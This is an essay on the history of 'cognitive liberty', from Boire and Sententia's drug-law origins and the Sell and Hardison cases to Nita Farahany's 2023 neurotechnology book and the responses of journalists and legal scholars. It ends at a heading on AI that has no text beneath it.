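# Cognitive liberty from its origins to Nita Farahany, and its spread in law and policy

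## Cognitive liberty before Farahany

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right of a person to govern their own brain and mental experiences. The term was more than twenty years old when Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, put it at the centre of her 2023 book on brain sensors and AI, although Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain*, an article on the book, credits her with calling for a right to "what she terms" cognitive liberty. The term's inventors had used it mostly to oppose drug prohibition and forced medication, so their work is the starting point for judging what Farahany added or left out.

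Neurotechnology means devices and procedures that measure, analyse or alter the activity of the nervous system. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Transcranial magnetic stimulation changes brain activity with magnetic pulses, and some implants both record and change it. In a report on the ethics of neurotechnology, UNESCO (2021) distinguished these technologies from drugs that act on the brain, but the first writers on cognitive liberty thought drugs and implants raised the same question.

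Freedom of thought is already a human right, guaranteed along with freedom of conscience and religion by Article 18 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, in binding form, by Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts have mostly applied it to what people think, especially their religion and beliefs. Cognitive liberty also covers how people think, including whether they are sedated, stimulated, hallucinating or left alone. No human rights treaty names cognitive liberty or contains provisions written with direct interventions in the mind in view. The usual explanation is that the drafters saw no need, because nobody could then intervene in a mind directly, but this seems a little too neat, given that surgeons were performing lobotomies in 1948.

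### The Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics

Richard Glen Boire, a Californian lawyer, and Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, coined the term "cognitive liberty". Boire came to it from drug law. He published *The Entheogen Law Reporter* from 1993 to 1999, according to Erowid's *Richard Glen Boire*, a profile on a website about psychoactive drugs. An entheogen is a psychoactive plant or drug that people take for spiritual ends, such as peyote or psilocybin mushrooms. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Richard Glen Boire, J.D*, he thought entheogens were the closest real-world test case for the legal problems that later brain technologies would bring.

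The two ran a small non-profit in Davis, California, the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics (CCLE). The center's website gives its founding year as 1999. Other accounts give 2000, perhaps because the organisation started under another name, the Alchemind Society. Sententia dates the term "cognitive liberty" to 2000. On its website, quoted in *Psychedelic Drug Laws and the Right to Cognitive Liberty* (Woolfe, 2023), the center traced the origin of the phrase to psychedelics.

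The advisers fit that origin. SourceWatch's *Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics* lists them as they stood in 2013:

- Psychedelic researchers and campaigners, including Rick Doblin, the psychiatrist Charles Grob and the chemist Alexander Shulgin.
- Drug-policy reformers such as Lester Grinspoon, a psychiatrist who had argued for legal marijuana, and Douglas Husak, a legal philosopher.
- Civil libertarians, among them Ira Glasser, who had led the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation.
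- Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist best known for attacking coercive psychiatry.

There was a bioethicist too, Paul Root Wolpe, but this was not a board assembled to worry about consumer headsets.

Sententia and Boire defined cognitive liberty as each individual's right to think independently and autonomously, to use the mind's full power, and "to engage in multiple modes of thought". The last phrase goes beyond ordinary freedom of thought because it covers altered states of consciousness and the means of producing them.

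### From free speech to free consciousness

Boire's four-part essay *On Cognitive Liberty*, published in the center's journal between about 2000 and 2003, is the fullest statement of the original idea. It opens with a problem that later writers also faced. Outside influences constantly change people's minds, so the right cannot amount to "cognitive isolation". Boire asks whether it is violated by an advertisement, by a subliminal advertisement, or by giving a twelve-year-old Ritalin largely because a schoolteacher decided the child had attention deficit disorder. He answers that it depends on how finely the right is calibrated, but he never calibrates it. He turns instead to cases he considers beyond dispute, such as the CIA's MK-ULTRA programme, in which the agency gave LSD to Americans without their knowledge.

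Boire's argument starts from the First Amendment to the US Constitution. He argued that protecting the expression of ideas achieves little if the government can control how ideas form, so the amendment must protect consciousness at least as strongly as speech. He had some case law to support this. *Bee v. Greaves* (1984) concerned a man whose jailers drugged him with the antipsychotic Thorazine while he awaited trial. A federal appeals court reasoned that protecting the communication of ideas implies protecting "the capacity to produce ideas".

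Boire then turns to drugs, comparing the Catholic Church's index of forbidden books, abandoned in 1966, with the federal schedule of controlled substances that Congress enacted in 1970, which banned seventeen "hallucinogens". He argues that just as censors cared about the ideas in books and not the ink, the war on drugs is really a "war on mental states".

A sceptic will object that a government bans a book because of what readers will think, but can justify banning a drug by pointing to addiction or injury. A law can also burden a way of thinking without aiming at it. Boire calls the official rationale a decoy, but supports this claim with more rhetoric than evidence. He also concedes that the best argument for the value of these states is the experience itself, which the law forbids.

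The privacy precedents helped Boire less than he wanted. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home, and said that government had no power "to control men's minds". The Court added in a footnote that the ruling did not stop states from criminalising possession of narcotics, which Boire dismisses as non-binding. In *Ravin v. State* (1975) Alaska's highest court did protect adults who used marijuana at home, but it relied on the special status of the home, and Boire admits that the case was more about the home than the mind.

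In the last part, Boire uses John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) to set a limit on cognitive liberty, which does not include a right to do anything at all while intoxicated. Mill held that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. He thought the law should not punish people simply for being drunk, but that it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty and may forbid drink to someone who has already become violent from drinking.

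### Sententia's two principles

Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, took the idea to a new audience of people developing technologies that combined nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The paper presents cognitive liberty as a tool for "assessing and encouraging" such work, so it is not neutral about it. It sets out two principles. People who do not endanger others should not be compelled to take psychoactive drugs or use technologies that act directly on the brain. Nor should anyone be prohibited from using such drugs and technologies, so long as their use does not harm others.

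Sententia's two principles closely resemble Timothy Leary's "Two Commandments for the Molecular Age". Leary, the psychologist who became the best-known promoter of LSD in the 1960s, published them in *The Politics of Ecstasy* in 1968. The first forbids altering the consciousness of "thy fellow man", and the second forbids preventing him from altering his own. The resemblance does not prove that Sententia borrowed from Leary, though one of the center's advisers, Ralph Metzner, had been Leary's colleague at Harvard. Both of Sententia's principles make an exception for harm, which the wording of Leary's commandments does not. Because of this exception, someone who thinks LSD endangers bystanders can accept the second principle in full and still support prohibition.

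The CCLE's concept of cognitive liberty covered mental privacy as well as drugs nearly from the start, although people now tend to associate mental privacy with the later debate. In *A Bill of Rights for Your Mind*, a Better Humans interview from about 2004, Sententia said that cognitive liberty presupposes three things: privacy, meaning that what and how you think stays private unless you choose to share it; autonomy, meaning self-determination over your cognition; and choice, meaning that nobody should limit the capabilities of the mind. Sententia already saw brain scanning and "neuromarketing" as threats, but thought most of the techniques were still experimental.

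The vocabulary changed in the same way. When the center went to the Supreme Court in 2002, it described its cause as including autonomy over one's "own brain chemistry". Sententia's definition in *NeuroethicsShield*, written for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risks, instead includes autonomy over decisions about "the personal use of neurotechnologies".

In *Freedom by Design*, Sententia (2013) defended cognitive liberty to transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings, and criticised them for suggesting that people *ought* to enhance themselves. She saw the strength of cognitive liberty as protecting both people who want to alter their brains and people who do not.

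### Forced medication: *Sell v. United States*

A criminal case tested the first principle almost immediately. Federal prosecutors charged Charles Sell, a St. Louis dentist, with Medicaid fraud in 1997. Sell had a delusional disorder that left him unfit to stand trial. He refused the antipsychotic drugs that might have made him fit, so the government sought to medicate him by force.

Boire filed a brief supporting Sell, which Congressional Digest's *Forced Sanity* (2003) dates to 19 December 2002. The center argued that forced medication violated Sell's First Amendment right to freedom of thought, as The Badger Herald (2003) reported before the decision. Biographies of Boire call this the first freedom-of-thought brief submitted to the Supreme Court, though lower courts and academics had already been connecting forced medication with the First Amendment for about two decades.

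In June 2003 the Court threw out the order to medicate Sell and sent the case back. It did not, however, forbid the practice. The government may medicate a defendant solely to make him fit for trial if a court finds four things:

- Important governmental interests are at stake.
- The drugs are substantially likely to restore competence, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that undermine a fair trial.
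- No less intrusive treatment would achieve much the same result.
- The drugs are medically appropriate.

Campaigners who had been on the same side disagreed about who had won. The ACLU's *U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Order to Forcibly Medicate Mentally Ill Defendant* stressed that the lower court had failed to weigh Sell's liberty properly, and noted that he had already been confined for longer than the maximum sentence he faced. The Drug Policy Alliance's *Criminal Defendants Can be Forced to Take Mind-Altering Substances Before Standing Trial* called the ruling a victory for prosecutors. Both descriptions are fair, because Sell could keep refusing medication for the time being, but the government kept its power to medicate defendants by force.

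Sell, whom Boire had supported, came out ahead, but the Court did not adopt Boire's theory. The justices decided the case on the assumption that Sell was not dangerous. That should have settled it under Sententia's first principle, which rules out compulsion when a person poses no danger to others. The Court instead balanced Sell's interest against the state's. Following earlier cases about unwanted treatment, it based Sell's interest on the constitutional guarantee of due process, and it did not mention free speech.

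### A right to take drugs: *R v Hardison*

The second principle fared much worse. Casey Hardison, an American living in England, faced nine charges, six of them for producing Class A drugs, the most strictly controlled kind. The others included possessing LSD with intent to supply it and exporting ecstasy to the United States. Hardison represented himself at Lewes Crown Court and asked the judge to stop the prosecution, arguing that it violated his human rights. One of his main grounds was Article 9 of the European Convention. He argued that if a person is sovereign over their own "interior environment", and psychotropic drugs are a potent way of changing it, then prohibition interferes with freedom of thought.

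In *Judge's Reasons for Ruling on Abuse of Process/Human Rights Arguments*, Judge Niblett (2005) said that no professional advocate could have put the arguments with greater skill, but rejected all of them. The judge held that Parliament is sovereign, that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bound the court, and that the Act did not infringe the Convention. Even if it had, a Crown Court could not have declared the two incompatible.

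The judge decided the Article 9 point on precedent, with little need to consider the mind. In *R v Taylor* (2001), a defendant had pleaded religious use of cannabis. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's (2001) summary, prosecuting him infringed neither his private life nor his freedom of religion, even if the supply was for religious purposes. If Article 9 did not protect cannabis used in sincere worship, a general argument from consciousness was not going to succeed for LSD.

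Hardison had relied on *PIHKAL*, a book by Alexander and Ann Shulgin that includes instructions for making psychedelic drugs. Alexander Shulgin was one of the CCLE's advisers. In the ruling, the judge cited the book's preface against Hardison, quoting its warning that unauthorised synthesis risks "the tragic ruination of a life".

Hardison was sentenced to 20 years and served nine. From prison he petitioned the House of Lords, then the highest court, without success (*The Humble Petition of Casey William Hardison*, Hardison 2006). His case was a poor test of Sententia's second principle, which is easiest to defend for an adult taking a drug alone at home, because the charges of intended supply and export involved other people. The judge rejected the argument for other reasons, and never had to decide whether "thought" in Article 9 includes the state of mind in which a person thinks. In *Drugs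 and Human Rights*, Walsh (2010) reviewed a decade of such challenges to British drug law and still saw "untapped potential" in the Convention, although the cases themselves gave little encouragement.

### The academic bridge

By the time of the interview the CCLE was nearly out of money, and Sententia said the office would have to close unless funds arrived by the end of January 2005. The idea lasted better than the organisation, largely because academics took it up, though they were much more comfortable with freedom from outside coercion than with the right to use drugs. *Neuroprivacy and Cognitive Liberty* (2017), a chapter in a handbook of neuroethics, treats the former as clearly part of cognitive liberty and the latter as something that "some argue" for.

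One of the two most important contributions was *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, legal scholars in Germany. They called the right "mental self-determination" and proposed making it a crime to severely interfere with another person's mental integrity by undermining their control over their mind or exploiting an existing weakness. Their examples of presumptively wrongful interference include direct interventions that impair memory or willpower or change a person's preferences.

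Boire and Sententia had worried about corporations, but their legal work was aimed at the state. Bublitz and Merkel's offence would apply to everyone, including employers and private individuals, and would carry a penalty. They also began the calibration Boire had skipped, by treating interventions that act directly on the brain as generally more suspect than influences a person can perceive and weigh up, such as a friend's argument. Advertising remains a hard case on that test because it comes in through the senses but may still be designed to bypass a person's judgement.

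Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, then both working in Switzerland, approached the problem through human rights law. Their 2017 paper, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, listed cognitive liberty with three other rights. Mental privacy would protect information about the brain from collection without consent. Mental integrity would protect against harmful, unauthorised changes to brain activity, and psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of identity from alteration by others. Discover's *New Human Rights for the Age of Neuroscience?* brought the paper to general readers. The paper's list of rights became one source of what campaigners and legislators now call neurorights.

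Ienca and Andorno mainly separated the parts of cognitive liberty. Sententia had treated privacy as one of those parts, but they made it a right of its own, which a legislature could adopt without taking a view on the rest. They also limited their analysis of cognitive liberty to its negative sense, the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. None of their four rights protected Boire's mushroom eater, whose grievance had given rise to the term.

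## Farahany's version of the right

Unlike Boire, who came to cognitive liberty through drug law, Farahany came to it through criminal evidence. She asked what happens to a suspect's right to silence once the police can get answers from the brain. In *The government is trying to wrap its mind around yours*, an op-ed for The Washington Post, Farahany (2008) was already discussing remote brain monitoring as a way to prevent crimes and asking what would protect people once their thoughts were no longer private.

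### From the right to silence to a human right

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers testimony but not physical evidence, so the police can take a suspect's blood but cannot force a confession. A brain scan fits neither category well, because it is a physical measurement that may reveal what a person knows.

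In *Incriminating Thoughts*, Farahany (2012) worked through a hypothetical murder. A security camera films two masked men attacking a woman in her home, and she hits one of them hard on the back of the head before the other kills her. The police suspect her husband, who says nothing under interrogation. They could scan his brain for signs of the blow, measure his reaction to a photograph of his wife, retrieve his memories of that night, or record his brain's responses to their questions. Farahany pointed out that each of these yields physical evidence, so applying *Schmerber* faithfully would let the police compel all of it.

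Farahany proposed sorting evidence into four kinds: identifying (such as a head injury), automatic (such as a reaction to a photograph), memorialised (papers, photographs and memories) and uttered, aloud or silently. She argued that the privilege against self-incrimination spares a suspect from having to choose between lying, contempt of court and incriminating himself. An automatic reaction involves no such choice. She therefore predicted that the privilege would not cover identifying or automatic evidence, or even memorialised evidence that a person had created voluntarily.

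She did not welcome this result. She concluded that existing constitutional law was unlikely to protect mental privacy, and titled the last part of the article "Recognizing Cognitive Liberty". In *Searching Secrets*, Farahany (2012) examined the same problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. She warned of a "coming siege against cognitive liberties" in a law review article quoted in Duke Science & Society's *Watch what you think. Others can*.

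Farahany brought drugs into her account of cognitive liberty through tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. A stabbing victim who refuses reasonable medical treatment can recover less money from the attacker. In *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Farahany (2019) asked whether the same rule should apply to a rape victim who refuses propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that may blunt a traumatic memory if she takes it within hours of the attack. She used cognitive liberty to answer this question and to explain other puzzles, including whether the state may medicate prisoners to make them competent, the issue in *Sell*. In a draft of the article, Farahany (2014) called cognitive liberty an interest that courts and scholars had "only dimly recognized".

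Farahany wrote a proposal for *The Battle for Your Brain* in 2012, then set it aside because the issue did not yet seem urgent. She told Carnegie Council that she changed her mind in 2018, when CTRL-labs presented a wristband that picks up signals travelling from the brain to the hand. She thought people would buy the sensors if they fitted into a watch. Facebook acquired the company a year later. The book came out in March 2023. Farahany told Thought Economics that she chose a trade publisher over an academic press because she wanted a global conversation.

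### What she says she owes to others

By her own account, Farahany did not get the term from the CCLE. She told Carnegie Council that when she first wrote about cognitive liberty, probably in *Incriminating Thoughts*, "I thought I had cleverly come up with the term". She then found the center's work, and credits it with developing the concept and with "great insights about how the right should apply", but does not say which of those insights she used. In a later interview with Judicature, she said that she "first proposed cognitive liberty in 2012", though the idea had been proposed more than a decade earlier.

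Farahany's clearest debt to later scholars is the idea of proposing a new human right as well as updating existing ones. She had been thinking only of updates until she was persuaded by an article that Laurence Helfer, Brandon Garrett and Jayne Huckerby wrote on whether protecting innocent people from wrongful conviction called for a new right or an update to existing ones. On the Duke Law Podcast, she credited Helfer, a Duke colleague who sat on the UN Human Rights Committee.

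Farahany distances herself from neurorights. She told Thought Economics that writing on the subject "misses the point" because a person's mental life extends beyond the brain and the threats to it extend beyond neurotechnology. Her version of cognitive liberty overlaps with the list of rights that Ienca and Andorno published in 2017, but she had been using the term for five years by then, and the overlap alone does not show that either side borrowed from the other.

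### Three parts

Farahany defines cognitive liberty as the right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* describes it as a right to track and hack our own brains that bars us from "trespassing on other minds". The right has three parts. Farahany uses "self-determination" for both the whole right and one of its parts, which is called mental self-determination below.

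| Part | What it covers | Open to limits? | Existing right she would update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Information about a person's brain and mental states, including fatigue, attention and emotion | Yes, if a strong enough interest justifies a narrow exception | Privacy |
| Freedom of thought | Inner monologue and complex thoughts and images, against interception, manipulation or punishment | No | Freedom of thought |
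| Mental self-determination | Access to information about one's own brain, and the choice to enhance it, diminish it or leave it alone | Yes, chiefly to prevent harm to others | Self-determination of peoples |

Boire asked whether an advertisement violates cognitive liberty but never answered. Farahany tries to. Neuromarketing firms record volunteers' brain responses to advertisements and use them to adjust the advertisements. She told Carnegie Council that this, as companies now practise it, does not violate freedom of thought or mental privacy, because it differs little from older marketing. But she objects to "dream incubation" without consent. The brewer Coors worked with a researcher who exposed people to sounds and images of mountains and water just after they woke, when they were most suggestible, so that they would dream of something refreshing as they fell back asleep. Farahany does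 not object to the same technique as a treatment for trauma if the patient agrees to it. She admits that the line between these cases is hard to draw.

### Why she wants a narrower freedom of thought than Shaheed

In October 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, presented to the General Assembly the first UN report on freedom of thought. He argued that the right should cover far more than religion and belief. Farahany had discussed neurotechnology with his team while they were writing the report. She agrees that the right needs to expand, but not as far as Shaheed proposed.

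Farahany defines freedom of thought narrowly because it is an absolute right, which a government cannot restrict even for public safety. People constantly try to work out what others are thinking and to change it. Advertisers do this, and so does Farahany's three-year-old when she wants a popsicle. An absolute right against all such inference and influence would outlaw much of ordinary life. More probably, courts would start making exceptions, and the right would no longer be absolute. Farahany therefore confines it to the inner monologue and the complex thoughts and images in a person's mind. She leaves everything else to mental privacy, a right that other interests can outweigh.

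The drawback is that most of what today's devices detect, such as boredom or disgust, gets only the weaker protection. Farahany is also not entirely firm about the core, since she told Thought Economics that intruding on it would be permissible "rarely, if ever".

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, would do the updating. It publishes "general comments" on how it interprets the treaty. Farahany would have it declare that privacy includes mental privacy, and that freedom of thought protects people from having their thoughts manipulated or used against them. Both steps are fairly modest. Her proposal for self-determination is a much bigger change, because the Covenant gives that right to peoples, who may choose their own political status. She would extend it to individuals and their own minds, building on a right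 to obtain information about oneself that she says human rights law already recognises.

Farahany said in a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology*, that all this could happen "pretty simply" because states had already signed the Covenant. That is optimistic, because general comments carry weight but do not bind states, and China, the source of many of her most alarming examples, had signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

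### The argument for a new right

Her case rests on three premises:

1. Companies and governments can increasingly decode and alter brain activity.
2. Existing rights, as courts and UN bodies now interpret them, leave gaps.
3. One overarching right would close those gaps.

Claims about decoding are easy to exaggerate. Shen (2013), in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, warned that too much talk of *1984* and *Minority Report* could make the legal debate lose touch with scientific reality. Emily Murphy, a law professor interviewed by TalksOnLaw, thinks the technology is far from ready for forced use.

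Farahany concedes much of this. When the book came out, she told Carnegie Council that a single small sensor in each ear could not read complex thoughts, and she did not think it ever would. But cruder information can still do damage, especially when a company combines it with what a person is watching or buying. She described an experiment in which researchers flashed subliminal numbers at gamers wearing headsets and worked out their PINs from signals of recognition in the brain, though she added that others would need to replicate it many times. She argues that lawmakers will be too late if they wait for full mind reading.

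By the time of the Judicature interview, studies using generative AI to decode whole sentences had convinced her that she could no longer say "this isn't mind reading", as she had in the book. She still rated consumer EEG as less good at decoding words and images than states such as fatigue. Her reply to the sceptics works well for mental privacy, which covers fatigue and mood, but less well for freedom of thought, because she has narrowed that right to the complex thoughts that consumer headsets read worst.

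The gaps are more contested. Shen argued that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments probably both protect people against involuntary mind reading by machine, and that most scholars agreed. But Roth (2024), in *Neurosearches*, assumed that the Fifth Amendment would not prevent a compelled brain search, and argued that such a search could satisfy the Fourth. Police could obtain data from a commercial headset even more easily, because people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. No court had decided the matter. Even if Shen is right, these amendments restrain governments, not private employers.

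Farahany's argument is harder to make in international law. She said on Mindscape that the Human Rights Committee could say that privacy "obviously includes the right to mental privacy". If that is obvious, another right may seem unnecessary. Her best answer is that the people who wrote and interpreted the existing rights assumed that nobody could look inside a mind, so an employer who consults those rights today will find no rule about EEG data. An explicit interpretation would supply one and require the employer to justify the monitoring. This is a good argument for a general comment on privacy, but it does not yet show that a fourth right is needed in addition to the three updated ones.

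A fourth right also has drawbacks, because governments resist new human rights and each addition risks devaluing the rest. Farahany told Carnegie Council that her proposal did not require "brand-new rights", though on the Duke Law Podcast she called cognitive liberty "a new right". The two statements are only just compatible. The committee would declare a right that it considers implicit in existing law, so the name would be new, but most of the legal change would come from the three updates. She values the name for its symbolic force and as a guide for the updates.

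There may be a better reason to include access to one's own brain in the right. A legislature that cared only about mental privacy could ban consumer headsets, and a person with epilepsy who wanted one for early warning of a seizure would have to go without. A right of access would give that person grounds to object to the ban.

### A driver in an EEG headset

A haulage company could require its drivers to wear an EEG headset that detects fatigue. The Australian company SmartCap has sold such sensors, built into caps and hard hats, for more than a decade, and Farahany says that more than 5,000 companies have used them. Roth explains that drowsiness tends to reduce beta waves (13 to 20 cycles a second) and increase slower theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second). Software can turn these changes into a score, for example from 1 to 5.

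Mental privacy applies as soon as the headset records anything. In Nautilus' *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?* Farahany used fatigue monitoring to explain her default rule, under which the worker has the right and the employer needs a legal exception. The exception must serve a genuine purpose, and she also requires it to be "narrowly tailored" to that purpose, according to Duke Law Magazine's *Proposing a right to cognitive liberty*. She thinks this employer could qualify. On the Duke Law Podcast she said that if she were a trucker, she would rather give up a fatigue score than have a camera trained on her face for the whole drive. But the company would have to keep only the score, infer nothing else from the signal, and use the score for safety and not for firing people. That last condition will be hard to keep, because a company that finds a driver dangerously tired every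 night has to do something, and if it takes the driver off the road, the driver may lose the job.

The driver's signature on a consent form would be weak evidence of free agreement because, as Farahany accepts, workers cannot simply quit over a policy that every employer has adopted. At one Australian mine, a union with a right to review new technology kept SmartCap out.

Farahany's right would change the default rule more in some countries than in others. Roth thinks European data protection law does little here, because an employer needs only a legitimate basis such as safety. That understates the law's protection, since it also bars employers from collecting more data than they need. An American driver would probably gain more from Farahany's right than a German one.

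If the company measures only fatigue, it does not violate freedom of thought, because being tired is not an inner monologue. This is the practical advantage of Farahany's narrow version, since a broader absolute right might forbid the headset no matter how many crashes it prevented. But the company could also show drivers a union leaflet, record their reactions and discipline those who seem to like it. Farahany plainly wants to stop this, and she counts punishing people for their thoughts as a violation. Yet a brief feeling of approval is hardly a complex thought, so her definition leaves it unclear whether the absolute right applies or only mental privacy.

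Mental self-determination entitles the driver to see the data and to use a headset privately to learn when to rest. It also supports refusing to wear one at work, but that claim can be overridden because a driver who falls asleep endangers other people directly. A headset that stimulated the brain to keep the driver awake would be much harder to defend, since the company could protect the public by letting the driver sleep.

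### Drugs and enhancement in the two versions

Farahany's version includes both freedoms in Sententia's principles, the freedom to refuse changes to one's mind and the freedom to make them. Ienca and Andorno had limited their analysis to refusal, so in this respect her version is closer to the CCLE's than to theirs. Like Boire, she uses Mill's harm principle to limit the right.

Farahany gave much less weight to the war on drugs than Boire, who wrote about LSD and mushrooms. Her usual examples of changing one's brain are a glass of wine, law school, neurofeedback and treatment for trauma. She does defend enhancement, and told Mindscape that she saw little sense in Duke treating unprescribed cognitive enhancers as cheating, because people are always trying to improve their minds. But that dispute was about fairness among students, not criminal punishment such as Casey Hardison's 20-year sentence.

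Most of what Farahany adds to cognitive liberty concerns information. Sententia had already included privacy in it, and she and Boire had worried about corporations. Farahany adds a right to obtain one's own brain data, a default rule that anyone who wants another person's brain data must justify getting it, and a route to recognition through the UN. She also separates the absolute part of the right from the parts that governments may limit, which the CCLE's definition did not do.

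Farahany's version should, on a straightforward reading, protect Boire's mushroom eater. An adult who takes psilocybin alone at home is changing their own mental experiences, and Farahany told Thought Economics that only "direct and concrete harms" justify intervention, a stricter test than Sententia's exception for harm to others.

In the same interview, however, she loosened it. She asked whether society may object when someone erases so much of their own memory that others have to look after them, and left the answer to democratic deliberation. She also worried about soldiers taking propranolol, because people who feel no horror at bombing civilians may do it again. A defender of prohibition could make a similar argument about the burden addiction places on society, and add that elected legislatures have already deliberated about psilocybin and banned it. On this point the CCLE's version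 protects drug users more firmly than hers.

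## How journalists and legal scholars used the idea

At least one reviewer saw that Farahany's principles were hard to reconcile with drug prohibition. Writing in the June 2023 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, the reviewer praised her book but went further than she had, arguing that prohibition "clearly violates the cognitive liberties" of recreational users who respect other people's rights. The reviewer did not mention Boire, who had reached the same conclusion more than twenty years earlier.

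### The press in 2023

Reason's review stressed mental self-determination, especially the right to see one's own brain data without a doctor or regulator in the way. Farahany cites the US Food and Drug Administration's crackdown on health reports from the genetic testing company 23andMe as an example of what to avoid. The reviewer, a satisfied 23andMe customer, agreed with her. The review also approved of her argument that study drugs are unlike steroids in sport because sport, unlike life, is a zero-sum game.

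The reviewer was less careful about the technology, and repeated without comment the claim that a South Korean company's EEG device detects early signs of Alzheimer's with 90 percent accuracy. Suppose the device correctly classifies 90 percent of people with the disease and 90 percent of people without it. If 50 of its 1,000 users have early Alzheimer's, it will correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. People may still have a right to see the result, but a regulator might understandably want a doctor involved.

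Much of the other coverage consisted of interviews in which Farahany made her own case. Nautilus asked her a single question in December 2022, before the book was out, and printed her answer, which covered all three parts of the right. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also named all three in the introduction to its interview, and said she "calls this collection of freedoms the right to cognitive liberty". The Lifeboat Foundation reposted that introduction as *Neurotech's Battles Impact Our Brains' Future* (2023). The post credits only Farahany, although Sententia had written about cognitive liberty for the same foundation years before.

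The broadcasters concentrated on privacy. In NPR's *This law and philosophy professor warns neurotechnology is also a danger to privacy* (2023), the host, Ailsa Chang, called cognitive liberty "this idea that you introduce" and asked mainly about employers and the police. She did not press Farahany on whether the devices work, but Farahany volunteered that the science behind "brain fingerprinting", which looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime, is dubious. Farahany also described a defendant who wanted to use his own brain data to show that he had been having an epileptic seizure, not assaulting a police officer.

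Meghna Chakrabarti was more sceptical in WBUR's *'Battle for your brain'*, first broadcast in March 2023. She asked whether anyone knows how to read EEG signals. Farahany made her usual concession about inner monologue and added that eye blinks and muscle twitches interfere with the recording, but said the devices can be very accurate for states such as attention and stress. Chakrabarti also cited Wall Street Journal reporters who had visited a Chinese classroom where children wore EEG headbands. The reporters could not establish what the headbands measured or whether the measurements were accurate.

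Neither host mentioned Sententia or Boire. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Cognitive Liberty* wrongly says that Farahany coined the term. Retellings also tended to narrow the right. When Duke Law Magazine published a talk Farahany gave in April 2023, its introduction described cognitive liberty as "mental privacy", although she spent part of the talk explaining the right to enhance or diminish one's own brain.

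Ben Waber made the bluntest criticism in *Quick Read for a Quick Overview of an Important Topic*, posted on a readers' website. He complained that Farahany gave too much credence to statements from industry and researchers, but he admired her legal and philosophical analysis. He thought her book was more about the ethics of influencing minds than about neurotechnology.

### What could override the right?

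American legal scholars had their own literature on cognitive liberty before Farahany's book came out, so they could use the idea without relying on her. In *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, published in the Columbia Law Review Forum, Lawrence (2025) asked when a government would be justified in overriding cognitive liberty. Under US constitutional law, the government can override even a fundamental right if it has a "compelling interest" and the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. Lawrence thinks scholars have studied what cognitive liberty covers but neglected the reasons that could justify overriding it. He cites the CCLE's brief in *Sell* as an exception, though its discussion of those reasons is short.

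He gives two reasons for starting now, the first of them tactical. If a patient claims a right to use MDMA in therapy, a judge will ask whether everyone then has a right to use any drug for any purpose. A lawyer who can point to established state interests can answer that the state could easily justify regulating the extreme cases. The judge can then recognise the patient's right without fearing the consequences.

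The second reason is more speculative. Neuroscience may come to show that a teacher's reprimand, or even a gripping novel, changes the brain in lasting and predictable ways. Almost any regulation might then affect someone's cognitive liberty, and companies could use that right to defeat laws meant to protect people from them. Lawrence fears this "cognitive Lochnerism", named after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as a violation of freedom of contract.

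Lawrence draws on earlier cases to identify five interests a government might invoke: protecting children, protecting public health, preventing addiction, preserving the privacy of the home, and public safety. It is unclear how far these interests extend. A state might argue that "children" includes anyone under 25, because the brain is still maturing. It might also claim the power to protect vulnerable adults, or to treat social media like an addictive drug. The law on gambling gives some support to the last claim, because courts have long left gambling outside the First Amendment even though much of it is expressive.

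Someone must also decide what counts as psychological harm. Before 1980 the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed neither gambling addiction nor tobacco addiction. If states had needed a recognised diagnosis, they could not have cited addiction as a reason to regulate slot machines or cigarettes in the 1970s. But if legislators can decide what is harmful, the right may not restrain them much. Lawrence acknowledges that most of his other questions would become moot if courts accepted a general interest in the public's mental health. The right might also lose much of its force, since a government could defend nearly any drug law on that ground.

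*Cognitive Compelling Interests* draws little on Farahany and mentions her only in the first footnote, which cites her 2019 article on tort law and the Judicature interview but not the book. Lawrence draws more on Bublitz and Marc Blitz, an American legal scholar. They attribute the lack of a US doctrine on freedom of thought to the old assumption that no government could control a mind. Blitz also argued for a right to "mental autonomy" that covers how people shape their minds as well as how they use them.

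Mason Marks, another of Lawrence's sources, takes a position closer to Boire's. In a 2024 article, Marks argued that the First Amendment protects the flow of information within a person's brain, and that the government interferes with this flow when it restricts substances that help it. Boire had wanted free speech law to protect altered consciousness but lacked a good account of how it would.

Lawrence is mainly concerned with a constitutional claim against the state, whereas Farahany also wants cognitive liberty to restrain employers and technology companies. She treats freedom of thought as absolute, so no compelling interest could override it. Lawrence's questions are more useful for mental self-determination, where Farahany accepts limits but leaves many of them to democratic deliberation.

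### From brain sensors to AI

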